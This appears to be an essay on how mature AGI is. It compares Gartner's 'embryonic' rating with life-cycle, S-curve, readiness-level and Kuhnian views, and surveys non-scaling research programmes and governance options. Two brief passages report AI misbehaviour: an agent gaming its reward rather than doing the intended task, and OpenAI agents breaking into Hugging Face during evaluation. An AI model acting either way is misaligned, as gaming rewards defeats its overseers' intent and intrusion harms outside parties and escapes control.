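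Searching for a program is difficult because there are so many possible ones. With 100 basic operations, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, programs of six steps. If a trained network could narrow each step to five plausible operations, there would be only 5⁶, or 15,625. Ndea wants to use deep learning for this narrowing, as something like intuition about where to look, and to rely on the search for exactness.

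Some of the best evidence for this idea predates Ndea. In 2021 Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented DreamCoder, a system that solved problems by writing programs. It saved useful pieces of those programs in a library and trained a neural network to search with the enlarged library. DreamCoder learned to draw figures, process lists and recover some basic laws of physics from data. But its designers chose the starting operations for each subject. A general system would have to invent its own, even for problems that are hard to express as programs, such as calming an angry customer.

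Like Ndea, Google's AlphaEvolve searches for programs with the help of a neural network. If general-purpose models can find the programs well enough, a separate laboratory may have little left to contribute.

### Learning from experience

Large developers apply reinforcement learning to models already trained on a great deal of human text. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, want agents to learn mostly from experience. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that human data limits a machine to roughly what people already know. They propose that an agent learn over months or years from the results of its actions, with rewards that come from the world, such as exam results or health measurements, rather than from a person's opinion of its answer.

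A simple version of the method keeps an estimate V of how well things will go from each situation, and corrects it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The agent moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r. The number γ discounts future rewards, and α sets how quickly the agent learns. Suppose the agent values its old situation at 0.5, gets no reward and reaches a situation it values at 0.9. With γ at 1 and α at 0.1, the old estimate rises to 0.54. Over many steps, the agent learns which actions lead to a distant reward, without any human examples.

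The strongest evidence is AlphaZero, which Silver's team built at DeepMind. Given only the rules, it learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it beat the best programs of the time. In early 2026 Silver left to found a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to apply the approach more widely.

Keen Technologies has a smaller version of the same ambition. John Carmack, a programmer best known for the video game *Doom*, founded it in 2022 with $20 million, and Sutton joined him the following year. In May 2025 Carmack showed a robot that learned to play Atari games by watching a screen through a camera and moving a real joystick. The games are old and easy, but the robot had to learn in real time, with delays and imperfect controls. People routinely remember earlier games while learning new ones, and learn new games faster because of the earlier ones, but Carmack said that current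 methods still struggled to do either.

Experience is also hard to gather outside games. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself, but an agent can't practise running a company or treating a patient that many times. Rewards in the real world are often late and ambiguous, and an agent may find a way to raise its score without doing what anyone wanted. Silver and Sutton's approach needs an agent that learns from far fewer attempts. If agents that start from human text keep learning faster than those that don't, researchers will have little reason to stop using it.

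In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Supporters of large language models often cite the essay, but in a 2025 interview Sutton criticised these models because they imitate people and have no goals in the world. Like LeCun, he wants to apply computing power to other approaches.

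### Designing the parts of a mind

Much of the older AGI community works on cognitive architectures. Goertzel's current project, OpenCog Hyperon, stores facts, goals and programs in one large network of symbols. Several methods work on it, including logical inference, evolutionary search and neural networks. Goertzel hypothesises that these methods can help each other. For example, when logical inference runs into too many possibilities, another method may identify which ones to explore. Hyperon also has its own programming language, MeTTa, in which programs can inspect and rewrite other programs, and in principle themselves.

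Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, uses a single logic for everything. Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, so NARS treats no belief as certain. Each belief has two numbers. Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports it:

f = w⁺ / w

Confidence shows how much evidence there is:

c = w / (w + k)

Here w⁺ is the amount of supporting evidence, w is the total amount of evidence and k is a constant, usually 1. If NARS has seen one raven and it was black, "ravens are black" has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. After 100 ravens, 90 of them black, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence about 0.99. NARS can revise any belief when new evidence arrives, so it keeps learning while it works, which today's language models do poorly.

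Researchers presented work on Hyperon and NARS at the AGI Society's 2025 conference. The evidence for Aigo, entrepreneur Peter Voss's company, is older. Voss described its approach in a 2023 paper, and Gartner listed Aigo as a sample vendor in 2024. Its system combines a knowledge graph with neural techniques and is meant to learn concepts incrementally from a few examples. Small programmes can end without an announcement, so this evidence does not prove that work on any of the three has continued through 2026.

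The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has more money and government support. Song-Chun Zhu founded it in 2020 after a long career in the United States. He criticises "big data for small tasks" and wants the reverse, a system that learns many tasks from little data because it has a model of physical cause and effect, social life and its own values. In January 2024 the institute showed Tong Tong, a simulated child who tidied a virtual home without step-by-step instructions, and a second version followed in 2025. The institute compared the first version to a child of three or four, but it had designed both the character and the test, and a simulated home leaves out most of what a child deals with.

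No cognitive architecture has come close to the range of tasks that an ordinary chatbot can do. Supporters can fairly reply that none has had a comparable budget, but early language models also came from small teams, and they improved visibly whenever they were given more data and computing power. Evidence that Hyperon or NARS improves in the same way would be a much better argument for them than the elegance of their design.

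### The case against relying on scale

These programmes have different remedies, but they share most of an argument:

1. AGI must be able to learn continually, remember particular events, plan far ahead and understand cause and effect.
2. Current systems do these things badly or not at all.
3. The faults come from how developers build and train the systems, so larger versions will have them too.
4. Developers can't afford enough extra scale to make up for the faults in some indirect way.

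Whether AGI needs all these abilities depends on the definition. Gartner's clearly requires them, but a system with poor memory might still meet OpenAI's if it kept good notes.

The claim about current systems is well supported. The 2025 panel on the future of AI research from AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, found weaknesses in all four abilities, according to The Decoder. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories fits that finding, as do the Princeton-led tests, in which agents kept following failing research plans for days.

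Most of the disagreement is about whether further scaling will fix these faults. The critics have a strong argument about memory. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so a larger model still won't remember yesterday's conversation without one of the workarounds that Hendrycks's group objects to. This limitation matters less if the workaround is good enough.

The argument about cause and effect is weaker. The chapter on embodied AI in the panel's report, AAAI (2025), says that an agent that passively observes text or video typically learns correlations, while an agent with a body can act to test what causes what. But it also says a body isn't strictly necessary for this. A coding agent that changes one line, runs the program and sees what breaks is also experimenting, though in a simpler world than a robot's.

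According to a rough estimate from DeepMind's formula for training error, halving the part of the error that scale can remove takes about 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the data, and therefore about 90 times the computation. No company can repeat that increase many times. But this doesn't show that scaling will fail, because better methods can reduce the computation needed and a small fall in error sometimes brings a large gain in ability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a member of the AAAI panel, had a different objection. TechSpot reported his complaint that the huge investments in scaling came without a comparable effort to understand how the systems work.

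### The AAAI survey

AAAI also surveyed its wider community. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students. Some 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%.

In the report's paraphrase of the question about scale, respondents were asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% of those who answered said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". TechSpot described the question as being about more computing power and data for current models, and The Decoder's headline referred to language models. The report's phrase is broader than either description and could include reinforcement learning, robotics and systems that combine several techniques. Respondents may have understood it in different ways.

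The 76% figure is evidence that confidence in scaling was a minority view among these researchers, but the survey isn't a representative poll of the field. Few respondents worked at the companies that train the largest models. Academics may be more independent or may know less about unpublished results. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents.

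Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. This suggests that many respondents doubted scaling because they wanted a different mixture of methods. The survey is also from before the spring of 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. It didn't include a question about when AGI would arrive, so a respondent could reject scaling and still expect a breakthrough within a few years.

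### Tests that were supposed to need new ideas

Supporters of scaling reply that critics have made this kind of prediction before. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of common sense. In one question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it's too big, and the test-taker has to say what "it" refers to. Answering seemed to require knowledge about objects that simple word statistics wouldn't supply. By 2019 a language model with some extra training got about 90% of the questions right.

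Something similar happened with Chollet's puzzles. In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet wrote in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was "not enough" to beat their contest. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original version of the test. The contest strictly limited computing power, so this score didn't win it, but the score did show that a general-purpose model could solve the puzzles.

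Passing a test may show only that the test was easier than people thought. Researchers later found, for example, that some Winograd questions could be answered from associations between words. But this explanation becomes less convincing each time it's needed, and it can't account for everything newer models do in mathematics and programming.

The critics' better reply is that the successful systems relied on more than scale. Developers also added reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning, search over many possible answers, and tools that run code. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on ARC-AGI in December 2024, Chollet suggested that it was in effect searching for programs written in ordinary language, with deep learning guiding the search. If he was right, the result supported his hypothesis, even though a scaling company achieved it first.

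Both sides can therefore claim the same success. "Scaling current approaches will be enough" and "new ideas are necessary" are both hard to refute if any improvement that a large company adopts along the way can count as either a current approach or a new idea. Continual learning would make a fairer test, because nearly all the critics say in advance that scale won't provide it. If a developer used more data and computing power, but no new learning method, to produce a model that picked up an unfamiliar job over several months and kept what it had learned, that would count heavily against the critics. If the same ability arrived only after someone changed how models learn, the critics would have been right about what was missing, whoever made the change.

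## Other ways of judging maturity

Gartner's levels mostly describe a market, so they can't show whether AGI needs new ideas or only more scale. Consultants, engineers and scholars of innovation judge a technology's maturity in other ways, some of which depend much less on sales. These methods don't all lead to the same conclusion about AGI.

### Arthur D. Little's life cycle

The consulting firm Arthur D. Little used the word "embryonic" long before Gartner applied it to AGI. The firm's scheme, from the 1970s and 1980s, has four stages for a technology or an industry: embryonic, growth, mature and ageing. Academics use similar names, such as embryonic, growth, mature and decline in a paper quoted by the publisher Taylor & Francis.

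The economist Robert Ayres describes the life cycle as a metaphor from biology, with stages from conception and birth to senescence and death. The metaphor is a little misleading for young technologies, because an embryo has a known adult form and usually a known date of birth, while many technologies never leave the laboratory.

The firm's consultants judged a technology's stage from several indicators. Management textbooks usually give the two early stages roughly like this:

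| Indicator | Embryonic | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about performance | High | Medium |
| Investment in development | Low | At its highest |
| Range of possible uses | Unknown | Large |
| Main kind of work needed | Scientific | Applied |
| Patents | Rising, mostly for concepts | Many, mostly for products |
| Main barrier to newcomers | Scientific ability | Skilled staff |

AGI doesn't fully fit either column. Nobody knows how well it would perform, which suggests the embryonic stage. Under this scheme, companies should spend little on something so uncertain, but they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI data centres, chips and staff. They can justify the spending because it also pays for models they can sell now, so the investment figure is better evidence about those models than about AGI.

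Arthur D. Little also sorts technologies by their role in competition. In *Managing Technology Discontinuities for Competitive Advantage*, an article for the firm, Floyd (1996) advises companies to plan for today's key technologies, tomorrow's pacing technologies and the emerging ones that might matter later. As the firm usually defines them, a key technology gives a company its present advantage, and a pacing technology could soon change who has the advantage. For an AI developer, general-purpose models would be key technologies, agents that do research would be pacing technologies, and LeCun's world models might be emerging ones. AGI itself has no obvious place in such a plan, because it is the goal and these technologies are possible means to it.

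Floyd's example of flat-screen televisions shows why companies might invest heavily in an immature technology. In 1996 flat screens cost more than twice as much as picture tubes, came only in small sizes and had worse colour. According to Floyd, none of the manufacturers knew how to improve them. Canon, Matsushita and Philips were still developing flat screens, each with a different design, because larger picture tubes were becoming too big and heavy for homes. Flat screens eventually replaced the tubes.

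Like the flat-screen manufacturers, AGI developers are betting on several designs without knowing which will work. But flat screens already existed in portable computers, and everyone knew what a good one would look like. The manufacturers' spending was evidence that they expected to need flat screens, but it gave little indication of how close they were to making a good one.

### S-curves

The life cycle often comes with a curve. Floyd explains that a new technology improves slowly while the market is unsure of it, then quickly once it has proved its worth, then slowly again as it approaches physical or economic limits. The simplest formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

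N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N is the quantity at time t, such as the number of users or a measure of performance. K is the ceiling, r sets how fast N grows at the start, and t₀ is the time when N reaches half the ceiling.

If you know the ceiling, you can use the curve to judge maturity. A technology at 5% of its ceiling is young, and one at 95% has little room left. Early data don't reveal the ceiling, though. Here are two curves with r = 0.5:

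| Time | K = 100, t₀ = 10 | K = 1,000, t₀ = 14.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 12 | 13 |
| 8 | 27 | 36 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 |
| 20 | 99 | 937 |

At time 2 the curves differ by about 2%, which is less than the error in most real measurements. By time 10 the first curve is halfway to its ceiling, while the second is only 9% of the way to its ceiling, which is ten times as high.

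The curves start out alike because N grows almost exponentially when it is far below the ceiling:

N(t) ≈ K e^(−r t₀) × e^(rt)

Early data can determine the product K e^(−r t₀), but not the ceiling K and the midpoint t₀ separately. Multiplying the ceiling by ten and delaying the midpoint by ln(10)/r, or about 4.6 units of time when r = 0.5, gives nearly the same early curve. The proportional growth rate is r(1 − N/K), so it has fallen by only a tenth when N reaches 10% of the ceiling.

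Floyd warns against extrapolating from the first 10% of the data, since any scatter in the last few points can distort the whole curve. Physical limits can guide the forecast, but people misjudge those too. He wrote in 1996 that silicon components could not keep shrinking at the same rate for much longer, but chipmakers kept up roughly that pace for more than a decade.

It's hard to choose a vertical axis for AGI, which has no users to count and no agreed unit of performance. One possible measure is the score from Hendrycks's group, which rose from 27 for GPT-4 to 57 for GPT-5. A curve that levels off at 60 would mean that progress is nearly over and will stop well short of AGI, while one that levels off at 100 would mean that it will go nearly all the way. Both curves can pass exactly through those two points. People who disagree about scaling are in effect disagreeing about K, the level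 at which the curve flattens, and they can't settle that by fitting a curve to past results.

A slowdown in one method wouldn't show how mature the field is either. Floyd notes that a steady overall trend usually combines many technologies, and that most of the improvement at any time comes from one or two of them. When those reach their limits, developers turn to others. AI developers have already added reinforcement learning and longer chains of reasoning to pretraining, so pretraining could reach its limit while the field continued to improve.

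S-curves work better for adoption, because the ceiling is everyone in the target market. Hwang reported that more than half of target markets had adopted foundation models or applications built on them, which would put these technologies past the curve's midpoint. AGI adoption hasn't started, but it could still be fast once it does. In Floyd's experience, 80% of a market can switch within five years if a new technology is clearly better and no regulation hinders it.

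### Readiness and generality

Engineers often use technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step scale. NASA developed it in the 1970s, according to Science|Business' *European Commission report highlights the challenges of evaluating the maturity of EU*. The European version runs as follows:

| Setting | Levels |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1: basic principles observed; 2: concept formulated; 3: experimental proof of concept; 4: technology validated in the laboratory |
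| Realistic test conditions | 5: technology validated; 6: technology demonstrated |
| Real use | 7: prototype demonstrated; 8: system complete and qualified; 9: system proven |

A technology moves up this scale when people show that it works in more demanding conditions, whether or not it has a mass market. An instrument built for a single spacecraft can reach level 9 if it works as intended in space.

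The scale is easy to misuse with AI, because a technology can be ready for one task and far from ready for a more general version of it. Martinez-Plumed, Gomez Gutierrez and Hernandez-Orallo (2020) therefore plotted readiness against generality in *AI Watch Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*. The second edition, *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), covers more technologies. For each level of generality, the researchers looked for the most advanced research team or company as of 2020 and asked a panel of specialists to check their ratings.

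Home cleaning robots are their clearest example. Robots that vacuum a floor were at TRL 9, since they already worked in people's homes. These robots can map a room and avoid obstacles, but they don't have to pick anything up. Robots that handle varied household objects, for instance to fold laundry or iron clothes, were at TRL 3, with some working prototypes. A single robot that could do many different chores was at TRL 1.

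Maturity ratings for cleaning robots therefore ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom. Success at vacuuming hadn't brought the general robot much closer. Manufacturers were competing to add voice assistants and video calls to their vacuum cleaners rather than hands.

AI models developed differently. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave language models a high rating for language tasks, TRL 3 to 5 for tasks that also involve images, sound and other inputs, and TRL 1 to 3 for reasoning and common sense. Three years later, OpenAI was selling GPT-5, which handles images and sound. Hendrycks's group gave it seven of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, so some of the reasoning ability rated TRL 1 to 3 was already on the market.

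They had seen a hint of this. On their charts, readiness fell fairly gently as language models took on more general tasks, but steeply for cleaning robots. They thought gentle slopes were more promising, because a steep drop may mean that progress requires a fundamental discovery. But they warned that the slope depends on how you divide the levels of generality. Splitting one large step into three small ones makes the same technology look closer to success.

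AGI belongs at the far end of such a chart. These placements for the AI of late 2026 are rough, and no panel has checked them:

| Scope | TRL | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions and writing code under supervision | 9 | Customers use it daily |
| Research tasks of four to eight hours, without help | 7 | OpenAI's agents do real work but finish only about a third of these tasks alone |
| Whole research projects | 3 | Agents produced complete papers, but reviewers rejected them |
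| All cognitive tasks | 1 or 2 | Nobody has shown it even in a laboratory |

The top rating also needs caution, because daily use is weaker evidence of reliability for software that a company can release quickly than for a rocket engine. In *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, Lavin and Renard (2020) point out that modern tools make machine learning easy to deploy, but developers often rush the process. They adapted the readiness scale to bring some of the discipline of spacecraft engineering to AI.

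The bottom rating depends on what AGI still needs. The European scale starts with applied research, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues mention in a footnote that fundamental research would be a sort of "TRL 0", which they don't use. If AGI requires discoveries that nobody has made, as den Hamer believed in 2024, its basic principles are still unknown and it doesn't qualify for TRL 1. If the principles behind current models are enough, TRL 2 is too low, because those models would count as an experimental proof of concept.

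Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had a similar difficulty with cars that can drive anywhere a person can. They rated these at TRL 2 to 4 but said the category was ill-defined because it set no limit on driving conditions. "All cognitive tasks" has the same fault on a much larger scale. *RAIL* (2026), which describes an automatic classifier for AI readiness, resolves doubtful cases by taking the lower of the two levels. That would put AGI at TRL 1, but only because the rule favours caution.

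Readiness levels can also affect what researchers do. Many European funding calls ask for a particular TRL, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues worry that this tempts applicants to solve a simplified problem in a carefully chosen setting. A funder who wanted AGI research to look mature could get higher ratings by paying for less general work. Science|Business also reports that European project officers struggle to verify the ratings because they lack "resources, tools and expertise".

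### The attributes of an emerging technology

Scholars of innovation have tried to define "emerging" technologies, a term unrelated in their work to Gartner's level of that name. For *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) searched for papers with "emerging technology" or a close variant in the title and found 12 studies that helped define the term. They drew five attributes from these studies: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. The studies' own definitions had very little in common, with nine mentioning impact but only two mentioning novelty.

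The attributes change as a technology develops. In what Rotolo and colleagues call pre-emergence, the technology is very novel but has little impact. Several communities work on it, its boundaries are unclear, and growth is slow or hasn't begun. During emergence, growth speeds up, a community forms, and the technology becomes less uncertain and less novel. In post-emergence, growth and impact level off or decline. Rotolo and colleagues say it makes little sense to score the attributes in absolute terms, because the attributes depend on comparisons with other technologies in the same field.

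A technology can be radically novel because it works on a new principle or because people apply an old principle to a new purpose. Wireless communication began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves, and was novel again when people used it to communicate with lighthouses, broadcast speech and transmit data. AGI would be novel in what it could do, whatever principle it used. As Rotolo and colleagues expect while a technology is emerging, general-purpose models are losing their novelty as more companies copy the method, and alternatives such as world models are appearing.

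AGI's impact would be enormous but is still in the future, although general-purpose models have already changed how people write software. Researchers sometimes adjust the "prominent impact" attribute. *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022) cites a version for research topics that uses scientific impact instead. AGI research would score higher by that standard, since work on general-purpose models has influenced fields such as robotics.

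AGI is also uncertain, because nobody can put reliable odds on known outcomes such as its arrival by 2035. The technology is ambiguous as well, since people don't know all the possible outcomes and attach different meanings to it. More research might reduce the uncertainty but do little about the ambiguity, which comes partly from disagreements about what AGI should include.

Growth looks like the easiest attribute to measure, since researchers can count publications and patents. The European Patent Office's *Assessing the life cycle of technologies*, for example, plots the number of offshore wind patent families against the number of applicants from 2002 to 2022. A patent family groups patents for one invention in several countries. Successful technologies typically start slowly, then accelerate, mature and stagnate.

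Simple counts can mislead even for an ordinary technology. Rotolo and colleagues found that publications with "emerging technologies" or similar words in the title grew by an average of 12.5% a year from 1980 to 2013, but the database as a whole was also growing, by 4.9% a year. *Technology life cycle analysis method based on patent documents* argues that counting patent applications oversimplifies a technology's development. Its method uses several patent indicators and a set of technologies whose stages are already known. AGI has no obvious earlier technology to use as a guide.

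Counting AGI publications is harder still. A search for the phrase would find the AGI Society's papers but miss a lot of the research on language models, reinforcement learning and robotics that might lead to AGI. It would also include papers that mention AGI only because the term has become fashionable. Patent counts have similar problems, and would also miss any methods that companies keep secret. A search in early October 2026 found no existing counts of AGI publications or patents.

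Better counts might not help much. Rotolo and colleagues say that growth in an emerging technology doesn't yet show in publications and patents, and they suggest looking at funding instead. Funding for AI has grown fast, but it again mixes AGI with models already on sale. The number of AGI projects barely changed between 2017 and 2020, so how fast AGI research appears to have grown depends on the measure used.

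On most of these attributes, AGI as a capability is in pre-emergence, while general-purpose models are well into emergence. The remaining attribute, coherence, applies mainly to researchers.

### Whether AGI research is a mature science

Rotolo and colleagues use coherence to mean that researchers come together around a technology, stay together and separate it from the fields it grew out of. They associate post-emergence with a well-established community, whose signs include regular conferences and dedicated journals. The AGI Society has had both for years, although AGI doesn't exist. Most people who train the largest models work outside the society's community.

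The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had a more demanding idea of maturity. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a young field usually has several schools that disagree about fundamentals. It matures when one achievement convinces most researchers and becomes a paradigm, an example of what a good problem and a good solution look like. Researchers can then stop arguing about fundamentals and work on what Kuhn called puzzles, problems they expect the paradigm to solve. In the early 18th century, for instance, there were nearly as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Benjamin Franklin and his successors gave the field a common starting point.

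AGI researchers don't share a problem in this sense. Wang, LeCun and Chollet are each working on a different problem, and each would see a solution to the others' problems as useful but probably not as AGI.

Methods are more widely shared. The large developers all train general-purpose models in much the same way. DeepMind's formula for training error comes close to one of Kuhn's exemplary achievements. Other researchers can apply it, refine it and look for similar patterns elsewhere, as Meta's researchers did with world models for robots. An engineer whose model has a higher error than the formula predicts will probably check the data and the code before doubting the formula. Kuhn thought this kind of trust was typical of mature science.

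But the formula is about training models, and no accepted theory connects a model's error to its abilities or explains what general intelligence is. Most of the money has gone to the scaling school, but 76% of those who answered the AAAI survey's question on scaling doubted that it would lead to AGI. Kuhn expected rival schools to fade once a paradigm had persuaded most of the next generation, and that hasn't happened here.

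Researchers share many tests but often disagree about what the results mean, as they did when o3 succeeded on ARC-AGI. Kuhn described supporters of rival paradigms talking past each other in this way because each side judges the evidence by its own standards. Burnell and colleagues propose tests of mental faculties that might help, but several of these tests don't exist yet.

By Kuhn's standards, the study of general intelligence is still immature, although it contains a very productive engineering tradition. That doesn't mean AGI is far away, since people built steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics. Rotolo and colleagues left scientific foundations out of their definition because major improvements can happen without a scientific breakthrough. Their example is from the 1930s, when aircraft builders reduced drag by replacing domed rivets with flush ones.

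A mature science doesn't guarantee a working technology. Physicists have understood the basics of nuclear fusion for decades, but nobody has built a commercial fusion power station. A mature science of intelligence would still allow better forecasts, because researchers could say which parts were missing and roughly what it would take to supply them, as fusion researchers can.

### The verdicts compared

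| Method | What it measures | AGI as a capability | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner's levels | Products, vendors and customers | Embryonic | Above embryonic |
| Arthur D. Little's life cycle | Uncertainty, investment and the work still needed | Embryonic, apart from the investment | Growth |
| S-curve | Progress towards a ceiling | No verdict | Past the midpoint of adoption; ceiling on performance unknown |
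| Technology readiness levels | Proof that something works, up to real use | TRL 1 or 2 | TRL 9 for many supervised tasks |
| Rotolo and colleagues' attributes | Novelty, growth, coherence, impact and uncertainty | Pre-emergence | Emergence |
| Kuhn's account of science | Shared problems, methods and tests | Immature science | Mature methods without a mature theory |

The biggest differences are between the last two columns. A person who calls AGI embryonic and one who says the field is advancing rapidly may be applying the same method to different things. Investment is especially hard to classify because it belongs in both columns. Companies are investing in both the models they sell and the AGI they hope to build, and often use the same chips and staff for both.

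The methods also inform different decisions. Gartner's clients want to know whether there is anything to buy, a NASA engineer needs to know whether a part will work on a mission, and a corporate strategist has to decide when to move money from an old technology to a new one. A low rating on one scale may be irrelevant to the decisions the other scales inform. For example, customers could buy cleaning robots for years while the general-purpose version stayed at TRL 1.

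Most of the remaining uncertainty about AGI comes from the dispute over scaling. If current methods are enough, AGI's basic principles are already known, its TRL is at least 3, and the remaining work is mostly applied, as in Arthur D. Little's growth stage. If AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, it is below TRL 1, and the curve for current methods will level off before reaching it. The products, budgets and test scores of 2026 are compatible with both possibilities.

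## What follows from the rating and what does not

The "embryonic" rating supports the conclusion that nobody knows yet which AGI design will succeed, but it gives little support to the claims that AGI is more than ten years away or that governments can leave it alone for now.

### From "embryonic" to "more than ten years away"

The premises of this argument are that Gartner rates AGI as embryonic and that embryonic technologies are more than ten years from mainstream adoption. The first was true in 2024 and 2025, but the second is false by Gartner's own figures.

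Embodied AI most clearly shows that an embryonic rating doesn't imply a long wait for mainstream adoption. In June 2024 Gartner rated both it and AGI embryonic, with the same market penetration and benefit rating, but expected embodied AI to reach mainstream adoption in two to five years. Den Hamer wrote both entries, so the difference can't come from two analysts using the scale differently. Gartner also expected shorter waits than AGI's for two other embryonic technologies on that chart, AI-ready data (two to five years) and multiagent systems (five to ten years).

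A higher maturity level doesn't guarantee a shorter wait either. Gartner rated autonomic systems, which manage themselves and change their behaviour as they learn, one level above embodied AI but put them five to ten years from mainstream adoption. It gave the same estimate for first-principles AI, which builds the laws of physics into its models, although at least 5% of the target audience was already using it.

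Two technologies can have the same maturity rating but different expected waits, because maturity describes where a technology stands today, while the wait also depends on how much work is left and how fast it goes. Den Hamer thought embodied AI could draw on better simulations, sensors and robots that engineers were already building, but he expected AGI to need innovations that nobody had thought of. He also called embodied AI a critical step towards a possible AGI, so it makes sense that he expected embodied AI first.

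Gartner estimates that AGI is more than ten years from mainstream adoption, and it may be right. But the estimate is based on den Hamer's doubts about deep learning, which people can examine and dispute. "Embryonic" and "more than ten years" both reflect this one analyst's view of the field, so they are not two separate pieces of evidence.

### From adoption to existence

Gartner estimates the time until roughly 20% of the target audience has adopted AGI or is adopting it. Someone would have to build AGI before then, so the estimate does not imply that nobody will build it within ten years.

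Let E be the number of years until AGI exists, and L the lag between that date and mainstream adoption. Gartner's estimate is

E + L > 10

and all that follows about the arrival of AGI is

E > 10 − L

The inference works only if L is zero, which would mean that a fifth of the market adopted AGI the moment it existed. With more realistic lags, the 2025 rating allows much earlier dates:

| Lag between existence and mainstream adoption | AGI could exist any time after |
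|---|---|
| None | 2035 |
| 3 years | 2032 |
| 5 years | 2030 |
| 8 years | 2027 |

Nobody knows the lag for AGI, but there are some hints. Gartner says that innovations often take three to five years to move through the Hype Cycle. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022, yet in 2026 Gartner still found no generative AI technology at the Plateau of Productivity. The lag so far is almost four years from ChatGPT, or about six from GPT-3.

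AGI might spread faster, since it could do much of the work of installing itself and training its users. It might also spread more slowly. Den Hamer expected governments to ban or control AGI, and a lasting ban could keep adoption near zero however well it worked. A developer might also keep AGI for its own research. Gartner could then correctly report almost no adoption among its clients even though AGI was already changing the world.

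Den Hamer says elsewhere in his entry that AGI as he defines it is unlikely to emerge in the near future. That sentence, rather than the rating, supports an argument against an early arrival, although he doesn't say how long the near future is.

### Whether governance can wait

The argument for waiting is that AGI can't hurt anyone while it exists only in laboratories, and that officials know too little about it to write good rules.

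An AI system with internet access can do damage outside the laboratory before anyone sells it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

Gartner's scale would also make a poor trigger for legislation. A government that waited for AGI to leave the embryonic level would start writing rules after AGI had gone on sale, and legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but the Act didn't enter into force until August 2024, and many of its duties start later.

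Gartner does not tell its readers to wait, either. Den Hamer wrote that a better understanding of at least the concept of AGI is critical for steering and regulating AI, and he advised companies to prepare for regulation and set up their own governance. But most of this advice is about the AI that companies already use, so it does little to settle when governments should regulate AGI itself.

A better guide is the dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British Royal Commission in the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.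 Several decades later the real problems were obvious, but by then people had built cities around cars.

The dilemma weakens the case for waiting, because control is easiest when we know least. It equally weakens the case for writing detailed AGI rules now, since those rules may address the wrong things. The AI Act ran into this problem within a couple of years. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. They could do so fairly quickly because they already had a draft law to amend.

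Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that people can correct. That means watching for signs of error, limiting the damage a mistake can do, and avoiding commitments that would take years to undo. For AGI, this favours measures such as reporting incidents, letting outside evaluators into laboratories, and giving regulators the power to revise technical rules without a new law. These measures would be useful even if AGI is decades away, because they also apply to current models. A ban on one design would be harder to defend on these grounds, because researchers don't know which design would lead to AGI.

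A reasonable objection to early regulation is that even flexible rules cost money, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect the companies that already lead. Governments have to weigh this against the risk of regulating too late. A maturity rating isn't enough to settle this, because how bad the harm might be matters as much as how soon it might come. Governments regulate laboratory work on dangerous viruses, for example, even when it has produced nothing for sale.

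### Uncertainty about the outcome and the winning design

A much safer conclusion from "embryonic" is that nobody knows how AGI will turn out or which design will win. A technology that exists only in laboratories has no customers or competing products to show what it is good for and which version works best.

Gartner's Davis called the technologies on the 2023 chart "embryonic" and also saw "significant uncertainty about how they will evolve", according to APMdigest.

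Her remark that such technologies bring greater risks but potentially greater benefits for early adopters doesn't apply directly to AGI, because nobody can adopt something that doesn't exist. The people taking the early risk are developers and investors. Investors in OpenAI are mostly betting on general-purpose models, those in AMI Labs on world models, and those in Ineffable Intelligence on learning from experience. Whoever backs the right design early could gain enormously, but early backers of a technology that never works take on plenty of risk and get no benefit.

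Gartner advises clients to consider their appetite for risk when deciding whether to adopt a technology early or wait for others to prove its value. That is sensible for a company buying software, because the company bears most of the loss if the software fails, but many of the risks of AGI would fall on people who never decided to take them.

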